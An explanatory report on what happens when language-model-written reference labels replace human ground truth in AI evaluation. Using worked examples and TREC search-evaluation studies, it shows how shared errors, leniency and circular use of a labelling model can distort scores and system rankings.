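# When model-generated labels replace the human ground truth used for evaluation

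## What reference labels are and how models come to write them

An evaluation measures how well an AI system does a task. Many evaluations use an evaluation dataset, a fixed collection of items such as exam questions, web pages or chatbot replies. Each item has a reference label, which the evaluation treats as correct. Researchers also call this label the ground truth or the gold label. A dataset's reference labels form its answer key, and a system's score reflects how closely its output matches the key. Whoever assigns the labels is an annotator. For decades annotators were people, whether in-house experts, trained contractors, or crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now do a good deal of this work.

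Suppose a company wants to test a moderation filter, a program that flags harmful chatbot replies. It collects ten replies and asks three people to mark each one harmful or harmless.

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Reference label (majority) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 3 | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmful |
| 4 | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmless |
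| 5 | harmless | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 6 | harmless | harmless | harmful | harmless |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |

A majority vote settles the disagreements, so replies 1, 2, 3 and 5 go into the answer key as harmful. The annotators were unanimous on six replies and split on four. If the company publishes only the last column, readers can't tell which replies the annotators disagreed on.

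Now the filter reads the ten replies and flags 1, 2, 3 and 4. It matches the key on eight of them and scores 80%. Suppose that someone later has a language model relabel the dataset, and that the model's labels match Ana's on replies 4 and 5 and the old key everywhere else. The filter's score rises to 100%, although nobody has touched the filter. Ian Soboroff, who works on search evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states the general point: Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, writes that such scores are measurements "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe". One could even turn the comparison round, declare the filter's flags to be the truth, and compute a score for Ben. (He would get 80%.)

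### Grading outputs and writing the key

A language model can enter an evaluation in two places, and discussions often run them together.

An LLM judge grades other systems' outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common formats: the judge scores a single response, picks the better of two, or rates a response against a reference answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), separates multiple-choice items from open-ended ones. Multiple-choice items don't need an LLM judge because a simple program can compare the chosen letter with the key. Open-ended items have many acceptable answers, so a person or a model has to read each response, often using a rubric (a list of marking criteria).

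A labelling model writes the reference labels, usually before anyone tests a system, and evaluators then use those labels to score every system on the dataset.

Judging answers is easiest to distinguish from writing reference labels when the judge is given an existing reference. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model received a question, a candidate answer and the reference answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct. Eleven people independently labelled a random sample, producing 3,212 annotations in all, and agreed with the model 97.5% of the time on average. A judge in this position may misread the candidate answer, but it is supposed to accept the reference as correct. However, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges outside English by Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues, cites evidence that judges sometimes ignore the reference and rely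 on their own knowledge.

Without a reference answer, judging a system and writing reference labels become the same task for the model. For example, the company could show the ten chatbot replies to a language model and ask whether each is harmful or harmless. If the company wants to know how often its chatbot misbehaves, the chatbot is the system under test and the model is an LLM judge. If it wants to know how well its filter spots misbehaviour, the same ten verdicts, produced by the same prompt, are the answer key.

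Soboroff makes this argument about search engines, where a label records whether a document is relevant to a query. A search engine predicts which documents are relevant, and so does a model that writes the labels. Soboroff reasons that if people trusted the model's predictions enough to treat them as truth, they would use the model as the search engine.

Judging outputs and labelling data also merge when someone saves a judge's verdicts and reuses them. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, the verdicts became training labels for a smaller grader. One of the 33 papers that Doğruöz and colleagues surveyed ran a judge across 18 languages and treated its preferences as gold labels by default. The survey covered models that evaluate outputs and excluded papers in which models label existing text, yet Doğruöz and colleagues conclude that the two "grow increasingly indistinguishable", because model labels now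 go into benchmarks that evaluate other models. In *LLJ Cards*, a documentation scheme for LLM judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) count data labelling as one of a judge's uses. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat a judge's output as ground truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections to it.

Readers can infer fairly little from a paper calling a model a "judge". They learn more by checking whether a person set the standard independently of the model. If no one did, the model has in effect written the answer key.

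### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same item the same label. Ana and Ben agree on eight of the ten replies, or 80%. Some of that agreement would have come about by luck, and Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck. Ana and Ben each marked 40% of the replies as harmful. Two people who labelled at random at those rates would both say "harmful" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both say "harmless" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), which makes 52% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

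(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. For example, two annotators who each mark one reply in ten as harmful at random will still agree 82% of the time. For more than two annotators, researchers often use the related Fleiss' kappa, which is interpreted the same way.

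No single value of kappa is good enough for every purpose, partly because kappa depends on the number of possible labels and how common each one is. Even a high kappa doesn't directly show that the labels are right. If two annotators make the same mistake on an item (a shared error), kappa counts it as agreement.

People who run evaluations often care more about which system comes out ahead than about single labels. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems. If the human answer key ranks four filters W, X, Y, Z and a model-written key ranks them W, Y, X, Z, the keys agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on X and Y, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, compared human and model labels on the top 60 entries to a 2024 search evaluation and found a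 tau of 0.84. At that value, the two keys disagree about which system is better in roughly 8% of pairs, or about 140 of the 1,770 pairs that 60 systems make.

Two sets of labels can differ on individual items and still rank systems in the same or nearly the same order. Soboroff recounts a 1998 experiment by the search researcher Ellen Voorhees in which people disagreed about which documents were relevant, but the order of the systems hardly changed. Dietz and colleagues cite work on conversational systems where two methods ranked the systems identically, though their agreement on individual items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. If a relabelling project reports only a rank correlation, readers therefore can't tell how many of its labels a person would dispute.

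### Three kinds of label

When a model writes a label, how much the evaluation loses depends on what would make that label correct. The label "harmful" in the company's table could answer any of three different questions.

The first possibility is that the label records a checkable fact, such as whether reply 3 recommends more than the maximum dose printed on a medicine's leaflet. The label is correct if it matches the leaflet. A vote among annotators doesn't make it correct, since all three can misremember the dose. In principle, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model writes such a label, because anyone can check it against the source, but the danger is that nobody does.

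*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses reference answers written by a language model and defends them indirectly instead of checking them. It argues that if a reference answer were wrong, at least one of three leading models would have given a different answer and lost marks. All three scored 4.0 or above on 68.8% of items. Smaller models outscored the leading ones on fewer than 0.1% of items, a result that would be expected where the small models repeated an error in the reference answer that the better models had corrected. This is a sensible screen for random slips but much weaker against shared errors, since a mistake made by the labelling model and all three leading models would look exactly like a correct answer. Having engineers work through a sample of the problems would test the reference answers more directly.

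A label can also record how a written rule applies, such as whether reply 3 breaks section 4 of the company's content policy. The correct label is then whatever the policy, properly read, implies, even if the annotator thinks the policy is foolish. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation. The rules can be long, and the paper mentions a leaked set of Facebook moderation guidelines that ran to 300 pages. Disagreement in this kind of annotation is a problem to fix, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. A majority vote is a reasonable way to limit the effect of occasional mistakes. A model may well apply a clear rule more consistently than a tired contractor, but the company loses evidence about the rule itself. When three annotators split over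 reply 3, the company learns that section 4 has a gap, which may stay hidden if a single model returns one label.

A label can also record a person's opinion or preference, such as whether they personally find reply 3 harmful. Röttger and colleagues call this descriptive annotation. Each answer is correct if it reports what that annotator thinks, so Ana and Chloe can disagree without either being wrong. Their disagreement is useful data, and a majority vote discards part of it, often the minority's opinions. A "correct label" only makes sense relative to some population, and sampling a population takes many people. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 annotators for just 15 examples. A model's label for such an item is a forecast of what people would say. Even if the forecasts are good, a dataset that holds only forecasts contains none of the opinions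 it was meant to measure.

Many real labels fall between these kinds. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a search evaluation that Soboroff's institute sponsors, the person who invented a search topic decides which documents are relevant to it. That person gets written instructions, but another assessor with the same topic would make different choices.

A label's name doesn't show whether annotators applied a rule or gave their opinions. Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal views, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.20. The second group followed detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third group was asked the same rule-based question as the second but given only a short definition of hate speech, and their kappa was 0.15, no better than the first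 group's. The posts that members of the third group disagreed on also did not differ systematically from those that divided the first group, which suggests that people given only a short definition fall back on their own views. A dataset may therefore contain opinions even if its creators thought they were applying a rule. Anyone who plans to relabel a dataset should read the original annotation guidelines before writing a prompt.

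### Why people relabel, and what worries them

Human labels are expensive and slow to collect. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) report in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* that judging more than 86,000 documents for one TREC collection with 50 search topics took over 700 hours of assessors' time and about $15,000. At roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document, each label is cheap, but the total is more than most research groups can spend on a test set. Soboroff reports that a typical TREC task occupies a team of six contractors for two to four weeks, after training. A model can label the same documents almost at once, and Microsoft already uses OpenAI's models to judge relevance for its search engine Bing, according to Dietz and colleagues.

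Researchers sometimes use model labels because they would otherwise have none. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a code-quality benchmark of 54 directories of code, only 15 of which have human scores. The paper reports tuning a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human ones on average, then using it to label the other 39. It is unusually frank about this, explaining that the alternative was having no benchmark and declining to call the result "expert human labels". Another reason to use model labels is to correct old human labels, which contain known errors that a model can help find.

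Relabelling can still involve people. Faggioli and colleagues describe a spectrum from unaided human judgement to full automation. In between, people read model-written summaries, or accept or reject labels the model proposes. In this report, a label that a person only approves counts as a model label, and the term "human label" is best kept for one that a person assigns without seeing a model's answer for that item. The distinction matters because, in experiments cited by Dietz and colleagues, assessors who saw a model's answer first tended to go along with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong.

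The most immediate worry is circular evaluation, which means scoring a system against labels from a model that the system contains, was trained on or closely resembles. This is already a practical problem in search evaluation, where Soboroff and others dispute whether models should write answer keys at all. Another worry is inherited bias, and Dietz and colleagues list a preference for text from the labelling model's own family and a narrowing of the range of opinion. Faggioli and colleagues warned early on that a panel of models may not help much, because many models learn from similar web text and their judgements may be highly correlated.

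The last worry is losing the independent reference that human labels provide. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. If a relabelling project has overwritten the human labels and nobody kept a copy, evaluators can only run this check by paying people to label the items again.

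## What a model-written answer key does to scores and rankings

After the company relabelled its ten replies, its moderation filter scored 100%. Any later change to the filter's verdicts can only lower that score. If the engineers adjust the filter so that it stops flagging reply 4, which Ben and Chloe both thought harmless, its verdict will no longer match the model's label and its score will drop to 90%.

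### The ceiling argument

Soboroff extends this into a general argument against model-written keys. A search engine returns a ranked list of documents, and the list gets the highest possible score if it places every document marked relevant in the key ahead of all the others. The labeller, whether a person or a model, therefore sets the best performance that the evaluation can register. If a system is better than the labelling model, its results must differ from the model's labels somewhere, and the evaluation counts each difference as a mistake.

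This matters most when models improve quickly. If a company uses this year's model to write its answer key, next year's better model will find relevant documents that the key marks as irrelevant, and so will seem worse than the old one. Soboroff jokes in a footnote that developers would then discard each new model because it seemed to perform poorly.

A human answer key can also limit how high a system scores. TREC assessors read only the documents that participating systems ranked near the top, and the evaluation treats all others as irrelevant. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely example involving Rank1, a recent re-ranker (a program that reorders the results of an initial search). On TREC data from 2021, assessors had read at least 95% of the passages that older re-rankers placed in their top tens, but only 71% to 78% of Rank1's. Rank1 scored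 worse than the older programs, and Meng and colleagues think the missing labels are the likely reason.

Soboroff accepts human performance as the ceiling on what an evaluation can measure because search engines exist to extend people's ability to find and understand information, which makes human performance the goal. That reason doesn't apply to a labelling model, which the systems under test probably contain. He makes an exception for models with privileged information. If evaluators train a model on human judgments for the test topics, its labels can still measure systems that never saw those judgments. A 2007 project did something similar, training a classifier on an incomplete set of human labels to fill in the rest.

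The ceiling argument shows that scores have a cap, but it doesn't by itself show that rankings are wrong. A system that is more accurate than an error-prone key can still outscore its rivals, depending on which items the key gets wrong.

### How shared errors reverse a ranking

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a model-written answer key can reverse the ranking of the systems it is used to score. Proposition 1 covers yes/no tasks and assumes that each system under test is right on every item the labelling model gets right, and on some others as well. Under that assumption, a more accurate system always scores lower against the labelling model's key than a less accurate one.

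Suppose a model writes the answer key for 1,000 yes/no items and gets 840 right. System A answers 900 items correctly and system B 950, and both are right on all of those 840. Their errors therefore all fall on the 160 items where the key is wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, every error on those items matches the key and every correct answer is marked wrong. A matches the key on 840 correct labels and 100 incorrect ones, so it scores 94.0%. B makes only 50 errors, so it matches on 840 + 50 = 890 items and scores 89.0%, despite being more accurate.

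Now suppose that people write the key with the same 84% accuracy as the model, but their mistakes are independent of the systems' mistakes. A matches their key when both are right (0.90 × 0.84) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.16), which comes to 77.2% on average. The same calculation gives 80.6% for B.

| System | True accuracy | Score against the model's key | Score against the human key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
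| Copy of the labelling model | 84.0% | 100.0% | 73.1% |
| A | 90.0% | 94.0% | 77.2% |
| B | 95.0% | 89.0% | 80.6% |
| Perfect system | 100.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |

The human key's scores for A, B and the perfect system are all too low but in the right order. The model's key ranks the four systems exactly backwards.

Both keys are 84% accurate, so overall accuracy can't explain the difference. Only yes/no items on which A and B disagree can separate their scores, because exactly one of them matches the key on each. The model's key is wrong on every one of these items, while the human key is right 84% of the time.

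Random errors do harm too, because they shrink the true gap from 5 points to 3.4, and the company would need roughly twice as many items to detect it with the same confidence. It can solve that problem by adding items. When errors are shared, however, more items labelled by the same model would only measure the wrong ranking more precisely. Shared errors therefore do more damage than random ones, and the number of wrong labels matters less than whether the systems under test make the same mistakes as the labelling model.

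The example makes human labels look somewhat better than they are, because human errors are not fully independent either. A sarcastic reply may fool both annotators and filters, and a filter trained on human labels may learn the annotators' habits. Real systems also rarely meet the proposition's condition exactly. Dorner and colleagues defend the condition by citing earlier work that found the more accurate of two classifiers tends to be better item by item, for the most part.

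The researchers also tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a partly artificial experiment, they used GPT-4's answers, 84% of them correct, as the answer key. The systems they tested included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and two invented systems, made by correcting enough of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5% or 10%. GPT-4's labels ranked these systems in reverse order of accuracy. The researchers then used Llama-3-70B's answers, 79% of them correct, to rank the ten models that led a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. Llama-3-70B was one of the ten, and it necessarily scores 100% against its own answers. The ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

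Multiple choice reduces the effect because two systems can choose different wrong answers on the same item. Suppose the 1,000 items had four options each and wrong answers coincided a third of the time. A would then score 87.3% and B 85.7%, so the gap would be smaller but the order would still be wrong. If wrong answers never coincided, A and B would tie.

### Model-written keys at TREC

Search evaluation offers the fullest test of whether this happens in practice, because TREC has dozens of competing systems and trained assessors whose labels can be compared with a model's. Teams submit runs, each containing one system's ranked lists for all the queries. The usual score is nDCG, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of a list and equals 1 for a perfect order.

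In an early experiment in February 2023, Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel all 10,828 judgments from a 2021 TREC task, for about $112, and rescored the 63 submitted runs. The individual labels were poor. GPT-3.5 missed 1,994 of the 3,427 passages that assessors had marked relevant, and kappa was 0.26, compared with 0.52 in a similar experiment that used two types of human judgments. The rankings of the runs agreed far better than the labels did. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, report a tau of 0.86 between the two rankings, and the run that came first under human labels stayed first.

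Even so, Faggioli and colleagues warned against letting models take over relevance judging. Their main concern was that relevance ultimately means usefulness to a person, and "LLMs are not people". They also predicted that judging a system with the same model it contains would inflate its scores, perhaps to perfection, and might put systems that work differently, such as by keyword matching, at a disadvantage. Their own experiment couldn't test this prediction, because GPT-3.5 came out after the 2021 task and none of the 63 runs contained it.

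TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG, in which a language model answers questions using documents found by a search system) provided a larger test. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) analysed 77 search runs from 19 teams. The study used UMBRELA, an open-source copy of Microsoft's labelling method for Bing, with GPT-4o as the model. The queries came from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so that GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen any labels for them. UMBRELA labelled passages for all 301 queries, and assessors labelled 27 queries entirely by hand.

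On those 27 queries, the rankings from the two keys agreed with a tau of 0.89 when nDCG counted the top 20 results and 0.94 when it counted the top 100. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". They also tried two arrangements that needed less human work than fully manual judging. In both, assessors saw only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, and in one they also saw its labels. Neither agreed noticeably better with the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA did alone, so they saw no obvious benefit from the extra human effort. Soboroff is a co-author, although the paper cites his argument as the contrary position and says that the data will settle the question.

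The agreement comes largely from averaging. When Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the runs separately for each query, the average tau was only 0.55. UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors, marking 108 passages as irrelevant for a typical query where they marked 172. Leniency that raises every system's score equally doesn't change the ranking, but it does change the scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of model labels for a 2023 TREC task from the organisers and competing teams, and found that many preserved the order of the systems but gave different absolute scores. A team that relabels a dataset therefore can't compare new scores with old ones, even if the ranking stays the same.

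### The top of the ranking

Researchers usually need an evaluation to show whether a new system beats the best existing ones, so Clarke and Dietz replied to the 2024 paper by examining the top of the ranking. Including weak systems raises tau because they are easy to tell apart from strong ones. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, which means that the two keys ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs differently. The best system under UMBRELA's labels came fifth under human labels, and the best under human labels came sixth under UMBRELA's.

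The most striking drop was in a run that Clarke's own team had built to exploit the evaluation. The team gathered the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them for relevance, and then had it compare the top-graded passages in pairs. The team submitted the resulting order as a search run, which came 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels. Its prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so an entrant can benefit from resembling the labelling procedure without knowing exactly what it is.

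Few of the runs submitted in 2024 contained anything like UMBRELA. To see what would happen if all of them did, Clarke and Dietz re-ranked every run using UMBRELA's labels. They then scored the new runs twice, once with the same UMBRELA labels and once with the human ones.

| Systems compared | Tau, runs as submitted | Tau, all runs re-ranked with UMBRELA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
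| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Twelve of the re-ranked systems scored above 0.95 against UMBRELA's key but between 0.68 and 0.72 against human labels. An evaluator who saw only the scores from UMBRELA's key would conclude that these systems had nearly solved the task.

The inflated scores are stronger evidence than the negative tau. Five systems make only ten pairs, and a tau of −0.40 means the two keys disagreed on seven of them. A random order would produce a tau that low or lower about a quarter of the time (29 of the 120 possible orders). The result suggests that UMBRELA's labels no longer helped to rank the best systems, but it doesn't establish that they favoured the worse ones, as the labelling model in the yes/no example did. The simulation is also an extreme case, because the ranker and the key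 used the same labels.

Defenders of model labels can also point out that assessors judged only 27 queries by hand, so some of the disagreement near the top could be statistical noise, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. Rank correlations tend to fall in any group of closely matched systems, whoever writes the labels, and a second team of human assessors might also have disagreed with the first about the top 20. Upadhyay and colleagues say they lacked the time and budget to have more than one person label the same queries, so nobody can tell how much of the drop to 0.51 the model labels caused.

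Re-ranking also produced real gains in the simulation, where using UMBRELA's labels consistently improved the systems under human labels. Clarke's team had also entered a good-faith version of this approach in the competition, re-ranking the organisers' baseline with a relevance prompt. This moved the baseline from 9th to 4th place under human labels and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA's. The labelling model was therefore good at recognising relevant passages, and a sensible developer would want to build it into the product, but doing so makes the evaluation circular.

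Meng and colleagues tested circularity from the opposite direction, by converting the output of eight existing re-rankers from three families into relevant/irrelevant labels. These labels matched or beat UMBRELA's in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons with human assessors. On the 2022 TREC data, for example, labels from one version of Rank1 reproduced the human ranking with a tau of 0.94 on one measure, against 0.91 for UMBRELA. This supports Soboroff's claim that retrieving documents and labelling them are the same problem.

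Each of the eight re-rankers then served as the labelling model for an evaluation of all eight and BM25, a long-established keyword-matching method. In every case, the labelling model and its family tended to score highest. With RankLLaMA-7B's labels, RankLLaMA-7B came first and RankLLaMA-13B second, and the order reversed with RankLLaMA-13B's labels. When the labels came from one of the two older families, the other scored next best and Rank1 scored far lower, sometimes close to BM25. Excluding the labelling model from the evaluation would therefore not be enough to make it fair, since systems that work in similar ways can still benefit.

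### Significance tests and rank correlations

Before claiming that one system beats another, researchers usually run a significance test to check whether the difference is larger than chance variation across queries would easily produce. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, checked whether model labels give the same test results as human labels. They used five years of TREC data in which people had labelled some queries and GPT-4 had labelled others. Among pairs of systems with no significant difference under human labels, the model labels showed one in 54% to 94% of cases, depending on the year and the measure.

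Part of this arose because GPT-4 had labelled roughly three to eight times as many queries as human assessors had, and more queries make smaller differences detectable. When Otero and colleagues cut the number of model-labelled queries to match, the rate fell to between 36% and 72%. The model labels now also missed 6% to 32% of the differences that were significant under human labels. Some runs moved by more than 40 places between the two rankings.

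They may be going too far in calling the extra findings false positives, because the people and GPT-4 labelled entirely different queries. Two batches of queries labelled by the same people would also disagree about some pairs, and the study doesn't measure how often. A difference that falls short of significance on 43 human-labelled queries can still be real. When Faggioli and colleagues compared both kinds of label on the same queries, GPT-3.5's labels separated fewer pairs than human labels did, 65% against 72% on one measure. A team deciding whether to relabel should run the comparison on identical queries, ideally with a second set of human labels as a baseline.

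Even on identical items, a rank correlation may not reveal whether a labelling model's errors are random or systematic. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five current LLM judges with human votes in 4,000 head-to-head contests among nine systems. The median kappa was only 0.22. Measured against the human ranking, two judges' rankings had a tau of 0.89, two had 0.67, and one had 0.17. All five values were within the range expected if each judge disagreed with people at random. But with nine systems, tau alone can't distinguish random disagreement, which only adds noise to a ranking, from systematic disagreement, which can reverse it.

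The spread also shows how much the ranking can depend on the choice of judge. A tau of 0.89 among nine systems means that 2 of the 36 pairs are in the wrong order, and a tau of 0.17 means that 15 are. Price was a poor guide, since two low-cost judges agreed with people more closely than two larger models from Anthropic did.

### The 2025 results

The next round of the RAG track had a harder task and more elaborate labelling. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes queries several sentences long, called narratives, and a panel of five labelling models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Assessors judged 22 narratives by hand. The overview reports high rank correlations between automated and manual evaluation for whole runs, with more scatter on individual narratives, and calls the automated method "a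 reliable run-level surrogate for manual evaluation".

The published scores partly support this. The same ten runs lead under both keys, and the top two are in the same order. Among the ten, 11 of the 45 pairs swap places, for a tau of 0.51. Most of those swaps are between runs with very close scores; fourth and ninth place under human labels, for instance, are only 0.013 apart. A developer could use the model's key to find the leading group, but not to rank the runs within it.

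The results also show little sign of the score inflation that Clarke and Dietz found in their simulation. The best run scored 0.69 under human labels and 0.68 under the panel's. The organisers' entry, which re-ranked its results with a Qwen model closely related to one on the panel, came seventh under both keys and scored slightly lower under the panel's. One entry isn't enough to be sure, but a panel drawn from several model families may dilute the advantage of resembling any one member.

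However, the human labels of 2025 were less independent than those of earlier rounds. Two versions of GPT-4.1 drafted a list of the parts of the narrative, people reviewed and edited it, and assessors then graded each passage by counting how many of the parts it covered. The panel, which included GPT-4.1, used the same list. A shared list makes grading more consistent, but it probably also makes people and models agree more than they would if the assessors had decided for themselves what a good answer should cover.

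### Why a validation expires

Laura Dietz, co-author of the 2024 reply, argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that even a favourable validation result holds only for a limited time. Researchers validate a labelling model on existing systems and then apply it to later ones, assuming that its agreement with people will carry over. Dietz argues that this assumption fails because a successful validation changes what developers build.

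One researcher describes a co-adaptation spiral that can happen without anyone cheating. Researchers first show that a model's labels agree with human labels on a set of systems that mostly don't contain the model. Developers read the result and start using the model as a re-ranker, a filter for training data or a source of training labels. Their systems get better by human standards, so others copy them. The systems being tested increasingly resemble the labelling model, and the scores based on its labels begin to reflect a system's access to the model's preferences as well as the quality of its results. Companies may then deploy worse systems, believing they are better.

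Dietz expects technical fixes to become less effective over time. Evaluators can use several labelling models, vary their prompts or keep some labels hidden, but developers can build similar panels and prompt variations into their systems. She argues that developers can't install human judgment as a reusable component in the same way. This is a difference of degree, since developers do train models on human labels, and she accepts that a published validation set may leak into training data. Fresh human labels on new queries avoid that leak.

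Her paper is a short argument without new measurements, and the evidence for the full spiral still comes mostly from simulation. The 2025 TREC results show no collapse in agreement between whole runs, but they can't show what will happen once most entrants adopt the panel's models. A deteriorating key would not be obvious from its own output. The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* describes the failure as silent. A circular judge produces high, clean-looking scores because it shares the blind spots of the system it grades.

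Dietz would still let models do much of the labelling, provided that evaluators recheck certain conditions in every round. The labelling model should not share a family, prompts or training signals with the systems under test. It should answer narrow questions that people can inspect, such as whether a response contains a particular fact, rather than give one overall grade. People should supply something the model could not have guessed from the query, such as a list of facts that a good answer must include. Evaluators should also keep comparing the labels with new human judgments of current systems. She regards a leaderboard based on a model's labels as an extrapolation when it goes beyond the datasets, human labels and kinds of system on which someone has checked it. She concedes that it is getting harder for people to write test material that a model can't guess.

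## Finding out who or what produced each label

Evaluators can keep a labelling model separate from the systems under test only if they know which model produced which labels. A dataset's documentation may not record this. Model-generated labels can enter an answer key in several ways, sometimes without the dataset's publisher knowing.

### Relabelled and extended datasets

The simplest way to replace human labels is to run a model over every item. *Themis* (2024), which trains a model to evaluate generated text, gathered its corpus from human-annotated datasets and then had GPT-4 score every sample again because, according to the paper, many of the human annotations were sparse or inconsistent. The paper describes GPT-4 as an additional annotator that can be checked against people, so the human scores still matter, but anyone who later copied only GPT-4's scores would lose the human ones.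 Clear public cases of a model's labels silently overwriting human ones are hard to find, perhaps because the resulting file would look just like one that people had labelled.

The switch from human to model labels can also happen between experiments in the same paper. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) studies whether a language model's internal activity can be used to predict if its reasoning will succeed, so each label records whether a solution was correct. For the first model in the study, master's students labelled the test set and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9% to 94.8% of items, depending on the source of the problems. For the second, GPT-4o mini labelled everything, including the test set. The paper discloses this and advises caution, but a reader who remembers only that people annotated the test set will wrongly assume that the second model was also evaluated against human labels.

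Sometimes people label a small sample and a model labels the rest. For the code-quality benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. They rated each one on four qualities and overall, and settled disagreements by consensus. A model labelled the remaining 72%, so, as the paper acknowledges, most of its agreement figures measure agreement with a calibrated model rather than with people.

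In the calibration, the model closely matched the engineers on the same 15 directories that guided its tuning. That match is also little evidence of how closely it would have matched them on the other 39. Keeping five of the 15 out of the tuning would have provided a rough check.

### Filling gaps beside human labels

Search evaluations often have more queries than assessors can label. The 2019 set of TREC's Deep Learning track had 200 queries, and assessors labelled 43. In *SynDL*, Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined the 1,988 queries from five years of the track and used GPT-4 to extend the labels.

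It is hard to tell from the SynDL paper how many of the labels came from GPT-4. Its description reads as though GPT-4 labelled all 637,063 query-passage pairs, but Otero and colleagues, who used SynDL to study significance tests, say that GPT-4 labelled only the queries without human judgments. The published counts fit their account better. The five TREC sets contain 440,217 human judgments, and the averages that Otero and colleagues report imply about 198,000 model labels. Together, these come within 0.2% of SynDL's total, so roughly 69% of its labels appear to be human. Most of the human labels come from 2022.

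Mixing human and model labels can distort a ranking more than using model labels alone. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues tested this in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, using 28 systems from a 2023 TREC task on conversational search. When GPT-3.5 relabelled every document, its labels agreed poorly with people's (a kappa of 0.27 at best), but the resulting ranking had a tau of about 0.85 with the human one. To imitate the arrival of a new system, the researchers then took one system at a time, deleted the human labels for documents that only it had returned, and had GPT-3.5 fill the gaps. Systems moved further from their original place when GPT-3.5 had labelled more of their top ten documents.

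The likely cause is that GPT-3.5 gave higher scores than people did. Suppose a new search engine's top ten includes five documents that nobody has labelled, and a person would call two of them relevant. A lenient model calls four of them relevant. The new engine gets credit for two extra documents, an advantage that older engines scored entirely by people don't have. If the model relabels every engine's documents, they all benefit from its leniency. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues therefore recommend relabelling the whole pool when a new system has many unlabelled documents. When they filled in missing labels with a Llama model whose labels were closer to people's, systems stayed near their original rankings no matter how many labels were missing. This suggests that mixing sources does harm mainly when one is more lenient than the other.

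Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) got a more favourable result in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*. They deleted 90% of the relevant judgments from three TREC datasets and had GPT-3.5 replace them. The rankings matched the originals with a tau of 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.51 to 0.72 when they treated the documents with deleted judgments as irrelevant. But their test was easier because they deleted judgments at random, which spread the gaps across all the systems instead of concentrating them in a new one. They also deleted judgments only for documents that assessors had marked relevant, so a lenient model had no irrelevant documents to overrate.

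A publisher who follows the advice to relabel the whole pool should still keep the human labels. With two complete columns, users can compute both rankings on the queries that people labelled and see where they differ.

### People who approve or borrow a model's answers

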